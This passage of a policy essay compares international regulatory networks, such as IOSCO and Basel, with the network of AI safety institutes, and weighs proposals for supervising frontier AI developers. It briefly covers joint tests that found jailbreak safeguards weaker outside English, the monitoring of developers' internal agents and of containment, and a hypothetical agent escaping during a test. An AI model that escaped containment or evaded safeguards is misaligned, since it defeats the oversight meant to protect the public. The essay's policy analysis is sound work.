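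In 2017 IOSCO added an enhanced version for regulators with stronger powers. IOSCO's *EMMoU Frequently Asked Questions* says this version covers auditors' working papers, compulsory attendance at interviews, help with freezing assets, and internet and telephone records, but not the content of private communications. A regulator can sign up to all of these or leave out the internet and telephone records. Some of the commitments are weaker than they sound, since a witness must attend but need not answer questions, and a regulator that can't freeze assets for a foreign regulator only has to explain how to get them frozen locally.

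The enhanced version has no Appendix B and no penalty for not joining, and regulators have been slow to join. By the end of 2024, regulators from 32 jurisdictions had applied, and IOSCO had set up a group to find out why more had not. Kenya, Malaysia and Spain signed in May 2025, according to IOSCO (2025).

When IOSCO screens an applicant, the reviewers check only that its laws give it the authority it claims, but not whether it will use that authority against a well-connected local bank. If a signatory later proves unwilling, IOSCO can give it time to improve, review it, publish its failure, suspend it or expel it.

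### Do government networks work?

The American legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter made the best-known case for networks like these. In *The Real New World Order*, Slaughter (1997) argued that the state was separating into its courts, regulators, executives and legislatures rather than disappearing, and that each part was building ties with its counterparts abroad. In *A New World Order*, Slaughter (2004) imagined these ties becoming ever denser across the world. She offered networks of national officials as an alternative to the older model of international order, in which states act as single units, negotiate formal agreements and put great emphasis on verifying and enforcing them.

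Her argument fits the Basel Committee well, because a bank supervisor who agrees to something abroad can usually make banks do it at home. Officials from AI safety institutes can meet as often as bank supervisors do, but the argument fits them badly because most of their institutes can only ask AI developers to comply.

Pierre-Hugues Verdier, another legal scholar, doubts that networks achieve as much as Slaughter hoped, even when their members have powers. In his summary of the argument, *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009), he says that regulators answer to politicians and interest groups at home. When a standard would help one country's firms and hurt another's, each regulator defends its own country's firms. Diplomats could trade a loss on banking for a gain on fisheries, but specialised regulators have nothing else to trade, so they weaken the standard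 or accept the one that the most powerful countries want. Each regulator is then under pressure to apply the standard loosely, and the network can't prevent this.

Verdier tested this on banking, securities and competition law. The Basel Committee's first capital standards raised bank capital worldwide in the early 1990s, but banks gradually won looser treatment from their national regulators. Securities regulators in the main financial centres co-operated well against fraud. Offshore centres, which attracted business partly through light scrutiny, had much less reason to help, and powerful countries had to coerce them through other international bodies.

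*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009) defends networks in reply to Verdier. It points out that treaties also fail, and that grand institutions such as the United Nations are often inactive because they have so many members. It also argues that coordination is valuable in itself, since most contracts are agreements that benefit all parties. But it concedes that networks "do not work when we would most like them to work". The financial crisis was then under way, and the Basel Committee and IOSCO had offered very little response.

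Both sides therefore accept that networks handle coordination better than conflict. Agreeing how to score an AI test is a matter of coordination, because every institute gains from comparable results. Checking whether another member's most valuable company has broken a promise also requires enforcement, because the members' interests conflict.

### The institutes' network

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to co-operate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not join the network as separate members, while Kenya joined without having signed.

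The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped "safety" from the group's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its new coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its stated purpose is now to improve the science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI.

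In July 2026 the network still had the same ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China, which has the strongest developers outside the United States, is not a member.

That month the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, meant mainly for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how the document covers defining a test's purpose, keeping results comparable, getting the best performance from a model and recording what happened. Guidance on AI agents is to follow. This is useful technical work, but none of it commits a member to obtain a model for another, exchange confidential findings or check what a developer has promised.

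The network's members also openly pursue their national interests. Basel Committee members undertake to promote global financial stability and "not solely national interests", whereas CAISI will continue to advocate for American interests in the institutes' network, according to NIST (2026). Verdier would have expected this. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to hold models back from the British testers, which put the network's first chair in conflict with its current coordinator. The conflict ended when the US government changed its position.

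### What the joint tests found

The network ran three joint testing exercises in its first year. They are the best evidence of what its members can do together.

Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had published. They measured its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made things up when asked to answer from a given text. Small differences in the institutes' methods affected the scores, and so did techniques for making the model cheaper to run. Two institutes could therefore report different results for the same model without either making a mistake.

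In the second exercise, in early 2025, members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts that asked the models to do something harmful, such as reveal private information or help with a crime. Safeguards tended to be a little weaker outside English, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of all. The institutes used another AI model to mark the answers and then had people check them. The model and the people sometimes disagreed, so the automatic marks were not reliable enough to use alone.

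In July 2025 the network's members tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the tests on hacking. The institutes used tasks from public benchmarks and focused on problems with the testing methods rather than on how well each model did. The published list of participants includes every member except the United States.

These exercises brought in expertise that no single institute has. A tester in Nairobi can notice a bad Kiswahili translation that a tester in London would miss. But the first two used models that anyone could download, and none of the three was designed to check whether a developer had kept a commitment.

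### The steps of verification

To verify a commitment, somebody has to get access to the evidence, measure the right thing, confirm that the model tested is the one in use, share the evidence with the other parties, judge whether the developer complied, and respond if it did not. The table compares what the network can do at each step with what the EU could add through the AI Act.

| Step | Can the network do it? | What is missing | Could the EU supply it? |
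|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain access | Only to public models and to those a developer lends | Compelled information and examination | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Measure | Yes, if the evidence is in the model itself | Examination, if the evidence is in the developer's records | Largely, because it can demand documents |
| Confirm that the tested model is the one in use | Partly, for public products | Examination | Yes, for released models; less clearly for internal ones |
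| Share the evidence | Methods, yes; confidential findings only as far as each developer's agreement allows | A legal right to pass on secrets and a duty to protect them | Partly |
| Judge compliance | No | A common rule and somebody with authority to apply it | Only against the EU's own law |
| Respond | It can publish or protest | Corrective direction and sanction | Yes, within the EU market |

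An institute that holds a model's files can compute a digital fingerprint from them, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number. To confirm a match later, the institute has to compute the code again from the files on the developer's servers, so it needs access to those servers and has to trust their output.

Outsiders can make a weaker check by comparing a model's answers. In 2024 three Stanford researchers, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, examined 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them differed statistically from those of the model files Meta had published. An institute could likewise keep a model's answers from a pre-release test and put the same questions to the public product. A mismatch would not prove deception, because a new filter or a cheaper way of running the model can also change the answers. The method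 also can't check a model that the developer uses only internally.

### Could one member lend its powers to the rest?

The EU is the obvious candidate to obtain information for the network, since the European Commission can demand a developer's records and full access to a model. But the Commission holds those powers to enforce the AI Act, and can't use them just because the British or Japanese institute wants the information. IOSCO deliberately closed this gap among securities regulators by requiring each signatory to help the others even when it has no interest of its own in the case.

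The Commission is also limited in how it can share what it learns. The act lets it exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them. UK AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so they might not qualify.

IOSCO's questionnaire suggests a way round part of this problem, since an applicant doesn't need to hold the powers itself if another public body in its country has them. The enhanced version requires that body to help quickly, reliably and in confidence, without being held up by lengthy court challenges. South Korea's institute could point to the science minister, and France's to the European Commission. The institutes in Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore have no such body, at least for records about the training of a frontier model. Most of the network's members would fail a screening like IOSCO's today.

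### A training limit, step by step

No international agreement limits how much computing power a developer may use to train a model. Suppose governments adopt one with a cap of 10^26 operations, the threshold at which New York's law begins to apply. A former employee then claims that a developer outside Britain has trained a model with three times that amount. The British institute wants to find out whether the claim is true.

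To obtain access to a developer's training records, UK AISI would write to its counterpart in the developer's country, which would ask the developer for them. The developer could decline without breaking any law. If the developer is Chinese, UK AISI has no counterpart in the network. The EU could do better if the developer sells the model in Europe, because the AI Act requires the provider to document the computing power and time used in training. That requirement would not apply if the developer keeps its largest model for its own use, because it has not put the model on the European market.

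**Measure.** Even full access to the model would not settle the matter, because test scores don't reveal how much computing went into training. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less. For a standard model, engineers estimate the number of training operations with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the pieces of text it learned from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well under the cap. Training the same model on 125 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^26. Anyone with the model's files can count the parameters, but the number of tokens is in the developer's records.

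Outside evidence has a similar gap. Suppose the developer has a data centre with 50,000 chips, each of which performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform about 2.2 × 10^24 a day, so they would reach the cap in 46 days and three times the cap in 139. Satellite pictures can show the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but not whether the chips spent the 93 days after reaching the cap training the same model or answering customers' questions.

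The network could help a good deal with this step by agreeing in advance which operations count toward the cap. Developers often use one model to write training text for the next, and many continue training after the main run by rewarding good answers. Whether the operations used for this work count could determine whether a developer is over the cap.

Once the developer produces records of a run that used 9 × 10^25 operations, someone still has to confirm that this run produced the model in question. The developer might have started from an earlier model or split the work between two sites. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed that the chips save occasional snapshots of the model during training, so that inspectors could repeat a short stretch of the run and check whether it led from one snapshot to the next. This method needs special arrangements in the data centre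 and a right to inspect it.

A developer's training records would show competitors how it works, and its government may consider them a matter of national security, so that government may be reluctant to share them. IOSCO's memorandum lets a regulator refuse a request on grounds of essential national interest, an exception much easier to invoke for frontier AI than for a trader's bank statements. Governments that copied the memorandum for AI would have to narrow the exception or limit inspectors to reporting whether a developer was above or below the cap.

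UK AISI counts 1.2 × 10^26 operations because it includes the machine-written training text. The other institute leaves that text out and counts 9 × 10^25. Nobody has the authority to decide which count to use. The Basel Committee would not be a good model for settling such disputes, because it works by consensus and the developer's own government would have to agree. IOSCO's committees can judge whether a regulator has complied with the memorandum, but they leave decisions about firms to national authorities.

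The network could respond by publishing its disagreement or excluding the uncooperative institute. IOSCO's threats in 2013 had some force because its members valued their votes and committee seats. But excluding the American institute would hurt the other members more than it would hurt the United States, since most of the best models are American. The EU could fine the developer for false documents or other breaches of the AI Act, but the act sets no upper limit on training, so exceeding the new training cap would not in itself break European law.

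The British institute therefore can't confirm the claim unless the authorities in the developer's country have the necessary powers and want to use them. If they have the powers but would rather protect the company, the institute faces the problem Verdier described with offshore centres.

### Checks that need no consent

The training limit is hard to check, but other commitments are much easier. If a developer states that its published model refuses to help with biological weapons in any major language, all ten members can download the model and test it. This would be verification in the full sense, because their evidence would not depend on the developer's word. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models show that a government can do this even when the developer is in a rival country. However, the members can run these tests only after the model is published, and nobody can recall the copies if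 the claim turns out to be false.

An institute can verify less about closed models, but it can still buy access to a released product and check what its developer says about it. Such checks reveal little about what happens inside the company.

Private evaluators inside the companies could supply some of this missing evidence. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such work credible. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose what access they had. The institutes could require these conditions before relying on an evaluator's report about a developer they can't inspect themselves. The evaluator would still need the developer's permission, and access alone would not be enough, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access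 is not evidence* (2026) suggests.

Supporters of the network's narrow purpose can make a stronger argument from the joint tests. If two institutes get different scores from the same public model, the developer's government can defeat an accusation based on either score by disputing the method. Methods therefore have to be settled before any agreement that relies on them. They are also easier to negotiate while no company is under suspicion, because nobody yet knows whom a given method will hurt.

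Nuclear arms control offers some support for working in this order. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of seismologists, including experts from both sides of the Cold War, to work out how countries could exchange earthquake data and detect secret nuclear tests. The group worked for about two decades and ran large international trials. When governments agreed to ban all nuclear tests in 1996, the treaty's monitoring system drew heavily on the group's work.

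The seismologists, however, had an advantage that AI testers lack. Instruments in other countries can detect an underground explosion whether or not the government responsible consents, while a training run leaves most of its traces inside the developer's own buildings. Seismic evidence can still leave doubt about what caused a tremor, so the treaty also provides for inspectors to visit a suspected site, but they can't do so until it enters into force.

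## Should the institutes become supervisors?

The institutes' network fails mostly at steps where a member would need legal powers in its own country. A legislature could give those powers to its institute, to a separate new regulator, or to a private body that the government oversees. It could also decide that new powers would do more harm than good. Advocates of these options disagree mainly about whom to trust with discretion and how developers would react.

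### Bank-style supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Peter Wills argues that officials should oversee AI companies much as examiners oversee banks. He defines supervision as a combination of two powers. The first is to get private information without opening an investigation, for instance by reading documents, observing meetings and interviewing staff at any level. The second is to decide at their own discretion how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a launch.

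A statute would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. This is a light form of licensing because the developer gets permission by accepting oversight, without having to prove in advance that its model is safe. Supervisors would begin by collecting regular reports and spreading good safety practices among companies. They would delay releases, order changes or revoke licences only if they later found serious risks.

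Wills prefers discretion to fixed rules because many of the worst risks are still speculative and the technology changes faster than the law. A legislature that guessed wrong could burden harmless work or miss the real danger, and it might take years to correct the law, while a supervisor can ask different questions the following week. Fixed rules also give companies a target to work around, as banks did when they offered credit lines that lasted just under a year.

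Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three strict conditions for using supervision: no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. He thinks frontier AI meets all three. The third is the least certain, given how long examiners hesitated over Silicon Valley Bank.

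Some supporters want a more intensive version, which they call dedicated continuous supervision. A team would study one company for years and receive information from it continuously. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. They spent most of their time on the banks' daily, weekly and monthly reports, and occasionally examined particular subjects in depth. An AI team could similarly read regular reports on how a developer monitors its internal agents, and sometimes try to repeat a safety test that gave surprising results.

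The main argument for this version is that a model can cause harm before launch, as the Hugging Face hack showed. The team wouldn't need to be based permanently at the company. British regulators mostly don't station examiners inside large banks, although the OCC does in the United States.

#### Capture

Discretion makes capture more likely, and secrecy makes it harder to see. Wills accepts this, and adds that the danger grows when companies can pay far more than the government does. His remedies come mostly from banking:

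- move supervisors to a different company at least every five years
- make them wait several years before taking a job with a company they supervised
- examine one issue across all the companies at once
- give overlapping responsibilities to more than one agency
- have outsiders review the supervisors' work
- appoint somebody to argue the opposite case

Some of these measures fit AI badly. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a supervisor reassigned to a different developer every few years would soon run out of new ones. A new team may also be reluctant to overturn its predecessors' ratings, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. A waiting period of several years would put off the engineers an agency most needs, because a few years is a long time in an AI career.

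Examining one issue across companies looks much more promising. A supervisor could ask every developer how it stops an agent from leaving a test environment. A weak answer would stand out beside the others and be harder to excuse.

Wills also warns that companies may not know how to comply, that officials may act arbitrarily or block useful products, and that hackers may target a supervisor that holds developers' secrets. Supervisors can reduce the risk from hackers by examining a model's files at the company instead of taking a copy. The statute has to limit arbitrary action, and could do so by giving developers the published standard and the hearing that American banks get and Anthropic did not.

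### A regulator beside the institute

In Britain, the argument is often about which body should have the powers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) proposed giving them to both UK AISI and the regulators it works with. AISI could then have demanded models, training data and documents, and blocked a release that looked too dangerous. The paper argued that without such powers, testing an AI model is like testing a drug to the manufacturer's own standards, with nobody able to refuse approval. It estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested fees or a levy on industry.

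By July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute was calling for a dedicated regulator that would compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when harms came to light, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It praised UK AISI's technical ability but complained that AISI's work was disconnected from regulatory action. ControlAI, a campaign group, still wants to turn UK AISI itself into the regulator and proposes an American equivalent outside the Commerce Department.

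The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, universities and civil society, argues that becoming a regulator would threaten UK AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. It recommends putting the institute on a statutory footing, at arm's length from ministers, so that it can work freely with companies. The paper offers as a model the National Data Guardian, an adviser on health data that has statutory independence and issues guidance, while the Information Commissioner has the power to enforce the law.

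The two positions are now closer than they first appear. The Tony Blair Institute paper accepts that Britain may eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI, and notes a debate over whether ministers should hold interim powers. Its contributors disagreed about timing because the science of testing was still at an early stage in 2024. Models have since become far more capable, and the case for waiting has weakened.

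#### Would developers stop talking to the testers?

The worry that supervisory powers would make developers trust the institutes less is plausible. An engineer who tells UK AISI about a half-understood flaw today risks little. If the institute could fine the company, lawyers might want to approve every conversation. Developers have let UK AISI switch off their safety filters, and they might be less willing to do so for an authority that could use the results against them.

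But trust did not protect the institute's access in September 2026. Legal duties and secrecy rules make banks candid even with supervisors who can punish them.

Oli Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* proposes to address the worry by keeping the two bodies separate, with strict limits on what they can tell each other. UK AISI already keeps developers' secrets from regulators such as the competition authority. Ritchie is just as concerned about relying on goodwill. As models become more dangerous, developers have less reason to share them. A company might also prefer not to hear about a serious risk, since a warning could later help someone sue it for negligence.

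A problem with Ritchie's answer is that limits strict enough to reassure developers could keep the regulator from learning about the danger UK AISI had found. That would leave in place the gap the Ada Lovelace Institute complained of.

A law could deal with this by separating two kinds of testing. If the regulator orders a test, the tester would report the result to the regulator. If a developer volunteers a model for research, the findings would stay confidential unless they reveal an immediate danger. American aviation has a similar arrangement. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a pilot's licence, but it generally doesn't penalise an accidental violation that the pilot reported promptly to NASA.

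A body other than the tester can hold the power to order a developer to provide a model, as long as the tester has a duty to pass on what it finds. Skilled-person reports in British finance already work in much this way, as do the European Commission's outside evaluators.

The regulator would still need enough expertise to know what to order and to tell when a reassuring result is wrong. Without it, the regulator could repeat the SEC's failure to catch Madoff's fraud. Few people have that expertise, so the regulator would have to recruit some of them from UK AISI or compete with it for new staff. This is a drawback of having two bodies, particularly in the first few years.

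### A FINRA for AI

American proposals often start from the difficulty of hiring. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) puts the pay of a top AI engineer at about $1 million a year, more than Congress will let civil servants earn. Thomas therefore proposes that industry fund a private body to write and enforce the rules under a government agency's supervision.

His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. It can examine and fine its members, but its authority depends on the law and on the SEC:

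1. Federal law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, so a member can't escape by resigning.
2. FINRA's rules normally need the SEC's approval before they take effect, and the SEC can add to them or delete them.
3. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.
4. The SEC can inspect FINRA itself and penalise it for failing to enforce the rules.

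Without the SEC and the statute behind it, FINRA would be a trade association with strict rules for its members. American courts also object to private groups making binding rules without government approval, so an AI equivalent of FINRA would need a similar public authority above it.

In April 2026, Thomas proposed a private body that would examine AI developers under a government supervisor. Google adopted the idea in June, and in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked for such a body before the end of the year. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for one that would report to the SEC. Thomas doubts that the SEC has the technical skill to supervise it. He would instead split CAISI and make its model testers the core of a new supervisor in the Commerce Department. The testers would have statutory powers, but they would mostly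 supervise the private body, which would carry out routine examinations of developers.

The industry's support will make many people suspicious. Thomas's main safeguard is a board on which independent governors would outnumber those from industry by two or three, much as FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. The government supervisor could demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the private body failed to produce a good one. Thomas also expects developers to want their rivals examined, which would give the body some allies when it enforces a rule.

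But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, and few of them could damage it by withdrawing their support. An AI body might have five or six important members, some of which have invested in one another or supply one another with computing power. To dilute their influence, Thomas would collect its funding from companies that provide computing power, within limits set by statute.

Thomas argues that a private board would also have some protection from politics, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. But the supervisor above the board would answer to the president, and CAISI's director lasted four days in April. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the supervisor could change rules and let courts settle disputes. These measures would probably stop crude interference, but they would not help much against an administration that declined to approve or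 enforce anything.

Under Thomas's plan, foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them. American cloud companies could offer a foreign model only after it passed. Britain could not easily copy the voting rule, because most of the members it would need are foreign. If it excluded them, Google DeepMind might be the only large developer with a vote.

### Certification in return for legal protection

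*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be optional, but a developer that met a body's standard of care would gain protection from certain lawsuits.

Suppose a criminal uses a model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the model's developer. A certified developer would have legal protection against the claim because a user misused its model, while an uncertified one would have to defend itself in court. The protection would not automatically cover other claims, such as those under civil rights law.

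Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, so he wants private bodies to compete over costs, standards and methods of checking. He would have them certify whole companies because developers update models almost weekly, and because thresholds based on the size of a training run missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from later training. These are also good reasons for Wills's supervisors to study a company's practices as well as its latest product.

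Competition among certifiers could reward the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they graded, and gave top grades to many securities that later failed. Ball recognises this danger and includes safeguards against it. The government would oversee the certifiers, so the plan depends on officials who can tell a good certifier from a bad one.

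The legal protection offered for certification may also be too small or too large a reward. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for users' crimes, the protection is worth little and a careless company will not seek certification. If lawsuits are a serious threat, certification could leave the hospital with nobody to compensate it. A legislature could require insurance or a compensation fund, though developers would then gain less from certification.

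An institute could help run this system without gaining powers over developers. UK AISI could test whether certifiers' methods work, which is close to the role Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest for it in Britain's market for AI testing.

### The case against new powers

In *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) gives three reasons for doubting that governments can restrain AI development, though he accepts domestic rules on how people use AI.

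Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks like one that forecasts the weather. He also thinks the history of climate treaties shows that countries abandon agreements they find too burdensome, and giving up a military advantage would be a greater burden than cutting emissions. Finally, restraint on AI would mean giving up better medicines and higher productivity, so few governments could sustain it.

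Koonin expects pre-release safety tests to be ineffective because a model has so many uses and risks. He calls bank-style supervision a more sophisticated and "genuinely thoughtful" alternative, but the three constraints he describes still limit what it could do.

Koonin's argument works best against a global limit on development. He grants that domestic oversight can make companies within a country more transparent and accountable, which is most of what Wills wants from it. His point about detection also depends on scale. He observes that a developer can train a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers, but frontier training takes far more computing power, in data centres that are hard to hide. Supervisors inside the company could find out what the chips are used for.

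A more immediate objection, which Jonathan Reynolds raised, is that new powers might lead developers to delay products or leave the market. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides some evidence on this. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares the release dates in the EU and the UK with those in the United States, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or missing release.

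| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to the top-ranked model of the time | 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | None |

The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release and tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of them. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially uncertainty about using personal data for training. They attributed nine cases to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Delays became less common over time.

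The study shows that regulation can keep products out of a market, so Reynolds's concern is reasonable. The study provides much less evidence about safety testing. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but their data ended before the Commission could enforce its rules for general-purpose models. Britain had no compulsory tests to study. The percentages also combine short delays with products that never arrived, so they do not measure how much customers lost.

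Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more product delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to AI. This is a problem for supporters of discretion, because a supervisor that improvises could cause similar uncertainty and delays even if each of its decisions was sensible. To avoid this, it would need to publish guidance early and answer companies' questions quickly.

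GovAI found no publicly released model that developers had delayed or withheld in either market in the first five months of 2026. The larger interruption came in June, when Washington's export controls on Anthropic cut off users in allied countries without warning. A paper publicised by the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other, because commercial contracts gave those users no protection. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the controls may be an early sign of a wider turn to security in the industry. Britain had taken no powers over Anthropic at the time, but that restraint did not protect British customers from the cutoff.

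### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

All these proposals borrow something from finance, where supervisors have advantages that an AI authority would lack.

#### The companies are few and mostly foreign

An agency could afford to supervise developers intensively because there are so few of them. Assigning 20 people to each of six developers would take 120 supervisors, plus managers and specialists. But having so few developers would also make each one hard to punish. Suspending one of three leading models could disrupt hospitals, banks and government departments that depend on it, and the developer would know this.

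For most governments, the developers are also based abroad. A country can require a foreign bank to open a local subsidiary with its own capital, managers and records, so the local supervisor has assets to protect and people to question if the bank gets into trouble. But a frontier developer's British subsidiary might contain only a sales team, while the model, its training records and the engineers are in California.

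Britain could still make access to its market depend on cooperation, as the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested in 2024. Its market of nearly 70 million people is worth having, but is much smaller than the EU's. Only the United States has both the legal reach and most of the companies. A British supervisor would often have to rely heavily on the authorities in a company's home country, as the local supervisor of a foreign bank's branch does.

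#### There is no capital ratio for AI

A bank's capital ratio compares the money its owners stand to lose with its assets, weighted for risk. Under the Basel standards, a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs at least £8 billion of total capital, before extra buffers. If its capital falls to £7 billion, the supervisor has an agreed reason to act without having to predict how the bank might fail.

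No agreed number serves that purpose for an AI developer. Computing power measures the scale of training and a test score measures performance on one set of tasks, but neither measures how likely a disaster is.

The contrast with bank supervision is easy to exaggerate. Capital figures can mislead, as when Silicon Valley Bank reported healthy capital shortly before it failed, and bank examiners spend much of their time judging how a bank manages risk. AI supervisors could also start with risk management, checking what share of its internal agents a developer monitors, how long staff take to respond to an alarm, and who can switch off a safeguard. These facts would give the supervisor specific practices to criticise, though they would not prove that a model was safe.

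Wills's argument for discretion is stronger because there is no settled measure of how dangerous a model is, so a precise rule would probably measure the wrong thing. But without such a measure, discretion is also harder to control. A court can more easily check whether a bank is short of capital than whether an official was right to fear an unreleased model.

#### The state has less to offer in return

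Banks get valuable protection from the state. Deposit insurance persuades customers to keep their money in the bank, and a central bank can lend to a sound bank that runs short of cash. An ordinary American bank can hardly survive without deposit insurance, so the power to withdraw it is a very strong threat.

An AI developer needs neither. A government could offer other benefits, such as the protection from lawsuits that Ball describes, help against foreign spies or secret knowledge for testing. Thomas suggests making compliance a condition of government contracts. But a developer with enough private customers could do without most of these benefits, so an AI supervisor would depend more on its power to keep a product off the market.

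This difference weakens the supervisor's bargaining position more than it weakens the case for having a supervisor. Governments also supervise nuclear plants and aircraft makers, because an accident could kill people who had no say in the risk. Wills cites both industries as precedents.

#### Harm can come before correction

Bank supervisors usually expect to have time, as the Fed did with Wells Fargo. Even when supervision fails, deposit insurance can repay customers.

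An AI developer's supervisor may not get a second chance to prevent harm. If somebody uses a model's published weights in a biological attack, compensation can't undo the deaths. An agent that escapes during a test can also do damage within hours, long before a supervisor has drafted a letter to the developer.

A supervisor for AI would thus need more power to intervene in advance than a bank supervisor normally uses. It might have to approve the release of weights, or check containment before a developer runs a risky test. Drug and nuclear regulators already work this way. The supervisor's mistakes would harm developers more than an examiner's mistakes harm banks, because a bank can usually keep trading while it argues with the examiner. A developer waiting for approval could lose months to a competitor in another country. To limit the delay, the law could give the supervisor a short deadline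 and let any longer pause lapse unless a court extended it.
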